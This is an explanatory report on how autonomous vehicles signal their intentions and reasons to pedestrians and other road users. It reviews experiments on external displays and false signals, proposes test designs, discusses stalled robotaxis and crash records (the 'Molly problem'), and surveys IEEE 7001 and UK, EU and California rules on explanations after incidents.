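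| Kiwibot and Serve Robotics (delivery robots) | Eyes, and in some designs emoji or displays |

Drive.ai also tried to design a more polite-sounding horn. Waymo's cars can play a melody to help riders with low vision find them, and can give spoken or other audible alerts to emergency crews.

Companies have good reasons to keep signals simple. A light or a horn is easier to get approved than a screen, survives bad weather and needs no translation. Baidu and Pony.ai's choice also fits the evidence that people rely mainly on how a vehicle moves. But the two companies document little about how pedestrians respond. Pedestrians may manage well without signals, or there may be problems that nobody has published.

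Drive.ai and Navya had displays that could have shown a reason in words. The review describes their messages only in general terms and mentions none that named the person or thing a car was stopping for.

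## Testing whether people understand the message and whether it misleads them

A cyclist symbol on the front of the car might keep the woman by the van on the pavement. It might also mean nothing to her, or she might come to rely on it and step out on the day it is wrong. A designer can look for these problems in five tests:

| Test | What to measure | What should stop the design |
|---|---|---|
| Show the message to people who know nothing about it | What they think the car will do, and for whom | Many people do not understand it, or more than a few misread it dangerously |
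| Let people decide whether to cross in front of cars that yield to them, stop for someone else or drive on | How often and when they step out in each case | They step out more often in front of cars that are not stopping for them |
| Show wrong messages, and leave out expected ones | How many people act on a wrong message, and how soon the others notice | Wrong messages are likely to cause more harm than right ones prevent |
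| Repeat the encounters over days or weeks | Whether people still watch the car, and what they do when a fault comes late | People check the car's movement less and make more mistakes |
| Try the message on a street, on people who do not know about the test | Whether they notice it and cross differently | Hardly anyone notices it, or people cross less safely |

The tests start with the cheapest and safest and end with the most expensive. Deliberately wrong messages should be used only in the laboratory. The designer should set the limits for acceptable results before building the display, because afterwards it is tempting to excuse a bad one.

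### What people make of a message nobody has explained

Oidekivi, Nolte and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting externally expressed intentions of an autonomous vehicle*, asked 171 young adults in Estonia about signals that Ford and Mercedes-Benz had proposed. The respondents watched short animations, imagined that they were about to cross, and chose one of five answers. They could say that the car was yielding, that it was driving on, that the signal was only a decoration, or that it was probably meant for pedestrians but they did not understand it. The fifth answer was "other". This is how many chose the right meaning:

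| Signal | On an approaching car | On a stopped car |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz projection on the road: yielding | 78% | 76% |
| Mercedes-Benz light panel: yielding | Under 10% | 39% |
| Ford light strip: yielding | Under 10% | 15% |
| Ford light strip: driving on, or about to start | Under 10% | 26% |

About half of the respondents thought the lights on an approaching car were decorative. More understood the projection, probably because it looked like a zebra crossing, but over a fifth still misunderstood it even though looking at it was their only task.

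The same questions would not be enough for a reason message. A woman who chose "yielding" for the car by the van would be right, but might still think it was yielding to her. The designer should therefore ask whom the car is stopping for, and let people answer in their own words before showing them any options.

Some designers deliberately leave out the reason for the car's decision. Oidekivi and colleagues describe a light strip by Benderius and colleagues that follows the principle "show, don't tell". If a pedestrian and a cyclist reach a zebra crossing together, the strip shows that the car will stop but not which of them caused it to stop. An open question about why the car stopped would show whether people supply their own reason and how often that reason is wrong.

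A designer might sensibly stop if fewer than 85% of people understand the message, or if more than 5% misread it dangerously, for example by taking a cyclist symbol to mean that the car is stopping for them. Even if nobody made a dangerous mistake, the designer would need answers from about 60 people to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 5%.

It is less clear what to do with a message that people don't understand at first but learn quickly. Few people understood Habibovic and colleagues' light strip before someone explained it.

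Liu, Hirayama and Watanabe (2021), in *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction*, tried to measure what an explanation adds. In a closed car park in Japan, 32 people crossed in front of a Toyota Prius moving at about 4 km/h. The real driver sat on the left behind mirror film, and a dummy steering wheel was fitted on the right. In one condition, a second person sat at the dummy wheel and waved people across. In others, that seat was empty, with or without a display that read "ugokimasen", roughly "not moving". The researchers chose a message that describes the car rather than giving an order. They also wanted it to be slightly vague, so that a pedestrian might think the car had broken down and needed help.

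After each crossing, people rated how easy the car had been to understand and predict. The table gives the share of crossings after which they strongly agreed that it was easy:

| | Driver waving | Empty seat, no message | Empty seat, unexplained message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding what the car intended | 59.4% | 22.5% | 54.4% |
| Predicting what it would do | 56.3% | 18.1% | 42.5% |

The researchers then explained when the message appears and that it blinks twice before the car moves off. After this explanation, people found the car easier to understand, and their trust and hesitation reached the same level as with the waving driver.

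Some of this improvement may be due to practice. Everyone went through the conditions in the same order, so by the time they received the explanation, they had already met the car 15 times, and it had stopped for them every time. Participants also rated how easy the car was to understand, but the researchers did not check whether they had understood it correctly, so someone who wrongly believed the car had broken down could still have given it the highest rating.

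Most pedestrians will never get such an explanation, so a message that needs one should go on to the next test only if it leaves people who do not understand it no worse off than no message would. A light that half of pedestrians take for decoration might pass, but a symbol would fail if people confidently misread it.

### Crossing in front of cars that stop for something else

People may understand a message on a screen and still not act on it in time. The second test therefore has to include cars that do not yield, which the experiment by Luo and colleagues left out.

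Including cars that stop for something other than the pedestrian is just as important. *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* (Lee, Sidorov and colleagues, 2024) included them in a virtual-reality study of 30 people, who stood beside a single-lane road. To their left, cars were queuing at a red light 34 metres away. Two more cars came from the right at 48 km/h, and people could cross between them. The second car always slowed down. In 24 of every 30 trials it yielded to the pedestrian, and in the other six it rolled past to join the queue.

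Each person completed 30 trials with no signal, 30 with a slowly pulsing cyan band and 30 with flashing headlights. British drivers often flash their headlights to show they are giving way, although the official rules do not allow it. The car gave the same signal whether it was slowing for the pedestrian or for the traffic lights, and nobody had told the participants what the signals meant.

Many people crossed as soon as the gap opened, and many others waited until the car had nearly stopped. The telling cases are those in between, when the car was 6 to 39 metres away and clearly on its way to somewhere. This is how often people started to cross then:

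| | No signal | Cyan band | Flashing headlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car yielding to them | 21% | 21% | 34% |
| Car slowing for the traffic lights | 11% | 7% | 17% |

The car braked more firmly when it was yielding, which partly helped people tell whether it would yield. The flashing headlights made people bolder whether or not the car was yielding, and led to more collisions than the cyan band did. If the researchers had tested only yielding cars, the headlights would have seemed successful because people crossed sooner.

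A good message should lead more people to cross when the car is stopping for them and fewer to cross when it is not. Neither signal could do much of this, because each looked the same whether or not the car was stopping. A message explaining the car's behavior might, but the researchers did not test one.

The virtual street also needs more than one vehicle. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025) tested vehicles that project their intended path onto the ground. Fourteen people immediately understood that a single vehicle's projection showed its path, but nine found projections from several vehicles hard to interpret quickly as the vehicles changed what they were doing. Eye tracking, used in *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026), can show whether a display draws people's attention away from a second lane.

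### When the message is wrong

Two experiments with false signals gave almost opposite results. In *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019) had 18 people walk along a virtual pavement until a waste container blocked their way and they had to step into the road. A car approached from 39 metres away at 30 km/h. On its display, a green walking figure meant that the car would yield and a yellow hand meant that it would not. The researchers had explained both symbols to the participants.

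Each person completed 12 trials. For half of them, the display was wrong in the ninth trial, when the car either showed the green figure and drove on or showed the hand and stopped. In the 207 trials without a fault, people always did what the display indicated. In the nine trials with a fault, everyone waited, even when the car had stopped. Their trust fell sharply but recovered in the next trial.

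The researchers see the quick recovery as a basis for overtrust. Only two of the nine people who had seen a fault said afterwards that the car had not behaved as expected. But nobody stepped in front of a moving car, so the evidence of overtrust comes from ratings, not behaviour. The researchers also cite a significant difference between the two groups, but the group with the fault reported feeling *safer* on average over all 12 trials (4.31 against 3.88 out of 5). The sharp drop in the ninth trial is better evidence that people minded the fault.

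In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) gave people much longer to get used to a signal. Sixty people at the University of Leeds crossed a virtual single-lane road 50 times, in a room with the street projected around them so they could see their own bodies. The car came round a blind bend at 48 km/h. A white band of light pulsed most times the car yielded. The researchers had told everyone that the light meant the car was yielding, and that without the light it might or might not yield.

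Over 36 trials, the light came on 18 times and was correct each time. In the 37th, it came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept going at full speed. When it passed, 19 of 53 people (36%) were on the road, and the car hit some of them. In the 12 earlier trials in which the car drove past without the light on, only four of the 53 were ever on the road as it passed. The researchers had excluded seven other people who kept walking in front of cars that showed no light.

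The two results may be compatible. In Holländer and colleagues' experiment, only four or five people saw a green figure on a car that drove on. If each had a 36% chance of stepping out, the chance that none of them would was still 11 to 17%. They also had more time, 4.7 seconds before the car reached them compared with 2.8 seconds in Leeds.

A pedestrian can notice such a fault only by watching the car, and at first there is very little to see. The table compares the car in the 37th trial with one that begins to brake steadily when the light comes on and stops 3 metres short of her:

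| Time after the light comes on | Distance of the car that drives on | Distance of the car that brakes | How much wider the first car looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 31.3 m | 31.6 m | 1% |
| 1.0 s | 24.6 m | 25.9 m | 5% |
| 1.5 s | 17.9 m | 20.8 m | 16% |
| 2.0 s | 11.2 m | 16.3 m | 45% |

Suppose she takes 0.7 seconds to react to the light and then walks at 1.4 m/s. She enters the car's path after about 1.5 seconds, when the difference is barely visible, and would leave it after 2.9 seconds, by which time the car has already arrived. If she waits one more second at the kerb, the car that drives on looks about a quarter wider than the braking one would, and she has a fair chance of noticing. This roughly fits the Leeds results, where some people stepped back, starting about 1.9 seconds after the light came on. The simulator had no sound, so they could not hear whether the car was slowing.

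Such a signal can mislead someone even when it works properly. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that the light might come on because the car is yielding to another pedestrian or stopping at a crossing further along the road. They suggest teaching people that the signal may not be meant for them. A reason message could make this clear when people need to know it.

### How many wrong messages are too many

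Some people will act on almost any false signal, so a designer cannot insist that nobody does. The decision depends on how often the signal is wrong and how much good it does when it is right. Let *w*₀ be the share of stops at which someone wrongly steps into the car's path without any message, *w*₁ the share with a correct message, *m* the share at which someone does so with a wrong message, and *f* the fraction of messages that are wrong. The message reduces mistakes only if

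(1 − *f*)*w*₁ + *fm* < *w*₀

If *m* is 0.36, as in Leeds, and a correct message halves mistakes from one in 1,000 stops to one in 2,000 (invented figures), the message must be wrong less than about once in 720 times. The rule treats all mistakes as equally bad, but stepping in front of a car that is not braking is worse than stepping in front of one that is braking for somebody else. A cautious designer would therefore want a much lower error rate.

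People's ratings are a poor substitute for this calculation. After the first failure in Leeds, trust fell to around 2 out of 10, but it largely recovered as soon as the light was right again. By then people had seen one failure in 19 signals, which is too high a rate for anyone to step out relying on the light alone. In *Calibrating Pedestrians' Trust in Automated Vehicles*, Faas, Kraus and colleagues (2021) ask a more useful question, which is whether displaying the car's intent helps people to trust it the right amount and cross safely.

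False signals can also change how people feel without their noticing a conflict. In an online experiment with 149 people, reported in *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians*, people felt safer when a vehicle falsely signalled that it was yielding than when it gave no signal. But the younger and elderly pedestrians in *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* also considered how the vehicle moved when its signals were faulty, and judged the signals accordingly.

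Tests should also cover missing messages. *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* notes that researchers have paid very little attention to what happens when a signal stays off. In Leeds, people entered the road later when the car yielded without its light, which is slower but safe.

A reason message can mislead people when it is missing. If cars usually show a cyclist symbol when they are stopping for a cyclist, a pedestrian who sees only "stopping" may conclude that the car is stopping for her. The designer should drop the symbol if, when it is missing, people who are used to it step out more often than people who have never seen it.

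### Habit, hurry and other people

Longer experiments give some idea of what people will do after a hundred encounters, which a single session cannot show. In an experiment by Kaleefathullah and colleagues, one group normally saw the light a second before the car began to brake, and the other saw it a second after. The researchers repeated the false signal in the 50th trial. This time, none of the 28 people used to the early light was on the road, compared with five of the 25 used to the late one.

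The researchers had expected the early light to be more misleading, but they now suspect that it gave people enough time to wait and check whether the vehicle was braking, which they learned to do after the first failure. If this is right, showing a message early could help people catch its mistakes, provided they have already seen one. People in the traffic-light experiment also became more cautious over time and relied less on the signal alone.

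Experience can teach people to disregard a car's signal that it won't yield if the car always brakes for them. In *Effects of Pedestrian Behavior, Time Pressure, and Repeated Exposure on Crossing Decisions* (Colley, Bajrovic and Rukzio, 2022), 18 people each tried three times to cross a virtual street full of automated cars that all signalled they would not yield. The researchers had mentioned that the cars had emergency brakes. In all 54 attempts, the participant stepped out and forced a car to brake. The average wait on the pavement fell from 25.1 seconds on the first attempt to 17.9 on the third.

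This is weaker evidence of reckless habits than it looks, because the stream of cars never ended and people could finish the task only by stepping in front of one. When asked what they would do on a real street, 11 said they would wait and five said they would cross. But the result does show a problem that a comprehension test would miss. Participants knew what the signal meant, because the researchers had explained it, but they had learned that they could ignore it.

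In another part of the experiment, three simulated pedestrians crossed in front of a car that was signalling that it would not yield. Participants spent an average of 9.2 seconds on the pavement, compared with 14.6 seconds when they were alone. The external interface did not measurably weaken the group's influence. Someone standing beside the woman by the van could therefore undo the effect of a cyclist symbol by stepping out, and a test should include such a person.

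Colley and colleagues also tested a countdown of five vanishing circles on the bonnet of a stopped car. This could show people how long the car will stay, which a reason alone does not. They worried that people would rush to cross before the countdown ended, but found no significant change in how people crossed, and people reported less mental effort. However, nobody had any reason to hurry, so a better test would pay people a small amount for arriving on time.

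For the fourth test of a reason message, the designer could bring the same people back once a week for a month. The message would be right every time except once near the end, when it would be wrong or missing. The designer should compare this group with people who encounter the same fault in their first week. If the experienced group does worse, the message is leading people to stop watching the car.

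### Why the laboratory and the street disagree

In a review cited by Tran and colleagues, Rouchitsas and Alm noted that virtual-reality studies tend to find clear benefits from external interfaces, while studies with physical prototypes and hidden drivers give more varied and sometimes inconclusive results. The experiments above suggest several reasons for this difference.

Researchers make sure that people in their tests see the display. In Leeds, some people in the pilot tests overlooked the band of light, so the researchers made it brighter. That was reasonable for an experiment on what happens when people rely on a signal, but no one can adjust the brightness for every pedestrian on a sunny street. Asking people to pay attention to a display can also affect the results. Oidekivi and colleagues describe a test by Chang and colleagues in which a car with eyes helped about 67% of people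 make the right decision sooner. This rose to about 87% when the researchers asked people to pay attention to the eyes.

Virtual cars can't hurt anyone either, so some participants take little care to avoid them. Besides the seven people excluded in Leeds, Lee and colleagues left out one person whom the car hit in 17 of the 18 trials in which it was slowing for the traffic lights.

These differences exaggerate the harm as well as the benefit. People can't be misled by a light they don't notice, so on a busy street, probably fewer than the 36% in Leeds would follow a false signal. Disappointing field results don't show that a display is safe, because people may start to notice it after a few months and only then begin to rely on it.

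Even outdoors, most participants know that they are taking part in a study. In *Understanding the Headless Rider* (2021), 30 people encountered an automated shuttle with a working display in mixed traffic and considered its combination of awareness and intent messages safe. The pedestrians at Alcalá had also come to meet a particular car and, unlike many people in the hidden-driver studies, knew from the start that it was automated and that its decision concerned them.

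The most recent field example comes from Chemnitz, Germany, where two universities studied an automated shuttle on a campus in July and August 2026. idw's *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026) gives the initial results. In one study, the shuttle approached people at different speeds and appeared to be controlled by an automated system, a human driver or a remote operator. People generally rated the encounters as safe and comfortable, slightly less so at higher speeds. Who or what appeared to be driving made no significant difference to the ratings. In another study, how the shuttle braked and where it stopped substantially affected people's experience of the encounter.

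The universities have not yet announced how many people took part or how large the effects were, so the study may have found no difference between a human and an automated driver only because it was too small. Neither study is described as testing an external message, but the braking study would be useful preparation for such a test, because a designer needs to know which braking people already understand before judging what a display adds.

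### Testing people who do not know about the test

Researchers can keep people from expecting an encounter by inviting them for something else. A university could ask volunteers to try a navigation app on a route that crosses a quiet campus road. The vehicle would arrive as they reached the kerb, with a safety driver ready to brake. Afterwards, an interviewer would start with open questions, as in the Stanford study, and only then ask whether the vehicle had shown a message and whom it had been stopping for. The researchers would then have to explain the deception and let people withdraw their data.

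Each volunteer provides only one such encounter, which makes the method expensive. An operator whose vehicles already drive in a neighbourhood could instead switch the message on and off in randomly chosen half-hours and compare the video. Passers-by would behave normally, and differences in weather and crowds would average out over enough half-hours. Cameras can't record what people believed, so interviewers would still need to question some passers-by after they had crossed.

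Every message in a field trial must be true, and the vehicle must brake the same way with and without the message. The operator should end the trial early if more people step into the vehicle's path when the message is on than when it is off. The operator should also drop the design if hardly anyone notices the message, even if the few who do notice it like it.

### "Stopping" against "stopping for cyclist"

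None of these experiments compared a reason message with an intent message alone. A suitable test could combine the van and the hidden cyclist with the method of Lee and colleagues. In virtual reality, everyone would see a car that brakes and shows the word "stopping" on its front. For half of them, a symbol on the roof would also show whom it was stopping for. The other half would see a meaningless pattern of the same size and brightness, so that the groups differed only in the reason and not in how much there was to look at. Nobody would get an explanation, and these would be the situations:

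| What the car is doing | Symbol for the group with reasons |
|---|---|
| Stopping for the participant | Pedestrian |
| Stopping beyond the participant for a hidden cyclist | Cyclist |
| Stopping for the hidden cyclist, with the reason missing | None |
| Stopping for the hidden cyclist, with a wrong reason | Pedestrian |

The main result would be how many people step into the car's path when it is stopping for the cyclist, counting only each person's first encounter. The result would support showing the reason if clearly fewer people stepped out when the car displayed the cyclist symbol, and people still crossed just as readily when the car was stopping for them. If people hung back in both cases, the symbol would only have made them hesitate. If they stepped out just as often but could say afterwards that the car had been stopping for a cyclist, they probably understood the symbol too late.

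The missing and wrong reasons could still rule the message out. Showing a pedestrian symbol by mistake is more dangerous than showing a cyclist symbol by mistake, because it encourages a pedestrian to step into the road rather than delaying her by a few seconds. The designer could put the measured rates into the formula above to calculate how reliable the software would have to be.

Such a test needs far more people than most of those described here. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

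*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Suppose 17% of people wrongly step out when the message says only "stopping", and adding the reason halves this to 8.5%. The 17% is the figure for flashing headlights in the traffic-light experiment. Detecting the difference would then take about 240 people in each group. An experiment with 30 participants would most likely miss it, and the result could easily be mistaken for evidence that reasons don't help.

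The effect would be even harder to detect on the street. In the Nottingham study by Large and colleagues, 18 of the 43 people waiting to cross had noticed the display beforehand. If only 40% of pedestrians notice the symbol, and it halves only their mistakes, the overall mistake rate falls from 17% to 13.6%. Detecting that difference would take about 1,750 people in each group. That is too many for a university with one car and a hidden driver, but a taxi company that films thousands of stops a day could do it.

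## Explaining after the encounter

A symbol that passed all these tests would still tell the woman by the van only what she needs to know before deciding whether to step out. If the car had hit her or blocked her way for an hour, she would have time for a full explanation of its decision. She would also have a stronger claim to one, because the car would already have harmed or delayed her.

### Fifty minutes behind two Waymos

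In May 2026 a woman called Emily posted a video of herself stuck in her car at a traffic light between two Waymos that would not move. Wilson (2026) reports in *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move* that, by Emily's account, she had been there for 50 minutes and about ten green lights. She had called 911, and the dispatcher already knew about the cars and was sending an officer. "Is the officer gonna argue with a ghost?" she asked. Then one of the Waymos reversed and left a gap, and a woman from the car behind got out and guided Emily through it.

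Ten green lights is very few for 50 minutes, so at least one of those figures is probably rough. Wilson asked Waymo for comment but reported no answer, so the reason the cars had stopped is also unclear.

Emily didn't know the reason either, so she couldn't tell whether the cars were waiting for something ahead or had broken down. She didn't know how long the cars would stay stopped, so at every green light she had to guess again whether to wait or try to get out. She also had nobody to ask, and her caption was "Who can I yell at because what?"

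Emily had about 600 times as long to read an explanation as a pedestrian watching a car brake for 4.9 seconds. A display on the back of the car could have read "Broken down, help due 2:20". The company could estimate the time from earlier breakdowns, for example by using the time within which nine in ten of them ended. Even without an estimate, Emily would have known to start looking for a way out.

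Other stops have had reasons that would have been easy to give. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymos ran out of charge in holiday traffic that July and blocked the road for hours. The cars could have displayed "battery flat" as easily as "stopping", provided their displays still had power.

### Who can ask, and what they can learn

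People outside a vehicle could get an explanation in four main ways, but most of them are currently open only to officials or passengers:

| Means | Who can use it today | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number or code on the vehicle | Emergency officials in California; other people only if the company offers it | Who runs the vehicle and, if staff look it up, why it has stopped and for how long |
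| Remote operator speaking through the vehicle | Passengers, police and emergency crews | What is happening now and what the vehicle will do next |
| Incident report | Police and regulators; the public if a regulator publishes it | What happened, usually days later |
| Stored decision data | The company; investigators and courts that obtain it | What the software detected, predicted and decided |

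The California Legislature's *CA AB1777* gave manufacturers until 1 July 2026 to set up a dedicated phone line for emergency officials and fit each vehicle with a two-way voice device. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles also requires a response within 30 seconds, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

Emily had evidently not found a number for the public on either of her two Waymos, if there was one. Adding one would be easy. By the same rule as for the letters on an external display, the digits need to be only about 3 cm high for a driver 5 metres behind to read them. A QR code would have to be about half a metre wide to work at that distance, since a phone can typically scan one from about ten times the code's width. A public number might also spare the police some work. Maxwell (2026) reports in *As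 Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* that San Francisco officials told CNN that officers often have to help with stalled robotaxis.

Police officers can already speak to Waymo's remote staff through the cars, but they have to put their heads inside to do it. San Francisco's assistant police chief, Nicole Jones, describes their frustration with this in *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*, a 2026 WIRED report. A microphone and loudspeaker on the outside would help officers and would also let someone like Emily ask questions. Waymo would then have to deal with any passerby who wanted to talk, and its staff would need rules about what they could say about a passenger.

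Reaching a support agent helps little if the agent can't fix the problem. Becky Navarro, a rider in Austin, Texas, contacted Waymo's live support after her taxi went the wrong way. The car stopped in a traffic lane, and the agent apparently could do little about it, according to Futurism's *Pump the Brakes*.

Emergency crews mostly need an automated car to get out of the way. In March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin. The ambulance took another route, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), and a police officer drove the Waymo into a garage. An explanation on the car would not have cleared the road any sooner. An official quoted in Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) said the problem did not significantly affect patient care.

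California's new rules let officials send manufacturers a message naming an area to avoid. A manufacturer must then direct its cars to leave within two minutes, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. The blog also warns that the requirement for a voice device may encroach on federal authority over vehicle design.

### After a close call

A pedestrian who jumps back from a car may have no injury to report, but she will probably want to know whether it had detected her. The CNN investigation that Maxwell summarises found that San Francisco residents had reported close calls involving pedestrians, cyclists, schoolchildren and wheelchair users. Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That may well be true, and some residents may have misjudged how close the car came, but a pedestrian can't learn from Waymo's reply what happened in her own encounter.

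If she gave the time and place, and the company still had the recording, it could often tell her when the car had detected her. She might learn that it detected her four seconds earlier and was already going to stop, or that it detected her only after she jumped. The second answer would be worse news for her and much more useful to a regulator. A company has an incentive to volunteer only the reassuring answers. Arizona lawmakers proposed making companies report near misses to regulators, but the bill failed to advance.

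Such a rule would also need to define a near miss. If the software predicted throughout that the car and the pedestrian would not collide, it may not have registered anything unusual. Companies would therefore have to accept reports from people outside as well as alerts from the car.

### The Molly problem

A young girl called Molly is crossing the road alone when an empty self-driving vehicle hits her. There are no witnesses. What should happen next?

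A group at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, asked the public this question in an online survey. The group's chair, Bryn Balcombe, told Swissinfo that the "Molly problem" was a way to get people to focus on what information matters after a crash. Molly's family would be more concerned with what the vehicle had recorded than with the better-known trolley problem, which is about whom a car should hit if it cannot avoid everyone.

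Balcombe (2022) presented the survey's results. This is how they relate to questions the family might ask:

| The family's question | What the vehicle must have recorded | Respondents who expected it |
|---|---|---|
| When, where and how fast did it hit her? | Time, place and speed | 98–99% |
| Did it detect her, and when? | The first detection and its time | 96% |
| Did it recognise her as a human? | Each classification and its time | 90–91% |
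| When did it identify the risk of a collision? | Its predictions and their times | 93% |
| What did it do to avoid her? | Braking and steering, with times | 96–98% |

In addition, 88% expected similar records of near misses, and 73% expected a ban on driving software that could not provide such records. Anyone could take the survey, so the respondents may have cared more about the subject than most people do.

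Records like these can show the difference between collisions that look the same to a witness. Suppose the vehicle was travelling at 30 km/h and could brake at 6 m/s², so it needed 5.8 metres to stop. If it first detected Molly from 25 metres away, it had plenty of room, and something went wrong between detecting her and braking. If she came out from behind a van 5 metres ahead, it would have hit her at about 11 km/h even if it had braked instantly.

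In the second case, her family could still ask why the vehicle was travelling at 30 km/h past a van that hid the kerb. The company could answer only if it had also recorded what the software assumed about people it could not detect, and whether the software had evaluated a slower plan. ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021) likewise recommends that the developer show how the software predicted Molly's movements, how accurate the predictions were, and what other risks might have influenced the vehicle.

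The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has answered similar questions about a real death. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Molly's family would want this kind of answer, but it took a federal investigation to produce it.

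A vehicle can keep such a record only if it is already recording before the collision and saves the data afterwards. It might not register a light impact with a small child as a collision, so it could drive on and later overwrite the recording. The ITU report therefore treats detecting the collision as critical. A company should also save the recording whenever someone outside reports an accident, even if the software detected no collision.

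The family would then need someone to turn the record into an explanation. In *Explainability*, Omeiza and Kunze describe a method that combines what the vehicle observed, which road rules applied and what it did. They also report a study comparing types of explanation, in which people who were told why the car had *not* done something else did best on tests of their knowledge in every type of event except near misses. The question "Why didn't it brake sooner?" calls for this type of explanation. Whoever answers it must still check that the recorded reason was the real one.

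### How IEEE 7001 treats bystanders

The IEEE standard 7001-2021 has separate transparency scales for users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each runs from 0, meaning no transparency, to 5. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, explain the draft they helped to write. For robots, the levels for users and investigators are roughly these:

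| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual explaining how the robot behaves | A recording of its surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A timed log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's actions |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | The reasons for those decisions |
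| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

At level 1 of the public's scale, people must be unlikely to mistake the system for something that isn't autonomous, and it must identify itself at the start of any interaction. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. In the example of a hospital cleaning robot, level 2 means showing where the sensors are and publishing what data the robot stores and why. Winfield and colleagues don't mention a "why did you just do that?" function for bystanders, although their definition of transparency includes information about the causes of an action.

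A current Waymo taxi probably reaches level 1 for sighted people in daylight, when they can see its roof sensors and empty driver's seat. It could reach level 2 if there were also a clear public account of what those sensors record. That would not have helped Emily, who already knew the cars were Waymos and wanted to know why they weren't moving.

Passengers get some reasons on the screen, but they cannot ask the voice assistant why the car has just stopped, so the taxi does not reach level 3 for users. Its level for investigators depends partly on the format of its log. The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a car that recorded every reason in the company's own format would stay at level 2.

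A manufacturer can comply with the draft by reaching level 1 for just one of the five groups, so a compliant robotaxi could score 0 for bystanders. Winfield and colleagues recognise that a claim of compliance alone would be misleading and want a separate result for each group. They also hope for more specific versions of the standard, including one for automated vehicles. Under that version, bystanders could use a "why did you just do that?" function by phone or online, since they will rarely have time to do so in the street.

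### What the law gives the person affected

In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 lets someone injured by an insured automated vehicle claim compensation from the insurer without having to bring a product liability claim against the manufacturer. Molly's family could therefore receive money without learning why the vehicle hit her. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to implement fully in 2027, provides for official inspectors to investigate incidents in order to reduce future risks, not to establish blame. The family would depend on what the inspectors published for an explanation.

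UK and EU data protection law lets people request personal data that a company holds about them, including footage in which they can be identified. Footage might show Molly's family what happened, but not why the software acted as it did. The EU and UK regulations cover only living people, so if Molly had died, her parents could not use them to request her data.

Omeiza and colleagues argue that automated vehicles should not be exempt from the "right to explanation" in the EU's data protection law. That right covers significant decisions about a person based solely on automated processing of personal data. It is doubtful whether braking, or failing to brake, for an unidentified pedestrian counts as such a decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives a right to an explanation, but only for certain systems listed in its Annex III, which do not include a car's driving system.

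An injured person has a better chance under the EU's new product liability directive, 2024/2853, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence in a form that is easy to understand. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. This comes close to a right to an explanation, but she has to go to court to use it. The directive doesn't cover a driver who has lost only 50 minutes, and cars already on the market remain under the older directive, which has no such disclosure rule.

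California's police can now issue a notice to the manufacturer when an automated vehicle commits a moving violation. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours in serious cases. According to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicles Noncompliance* (2026), the department may restrict, suspend or revoke the manufacturer's permit if it misses the deadline. This process does not require anyone to explain the incident to the person affected. That person could sue and demand the company's records, but few people would do that over a blocked road or a fright.

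California could instead require companies to tell anyone who reports the time and place of an encounter whether the car detected them and why it acted as it did. Companies would have to check that the person had been there, so that nobody could use the service to learn about other people's movements.
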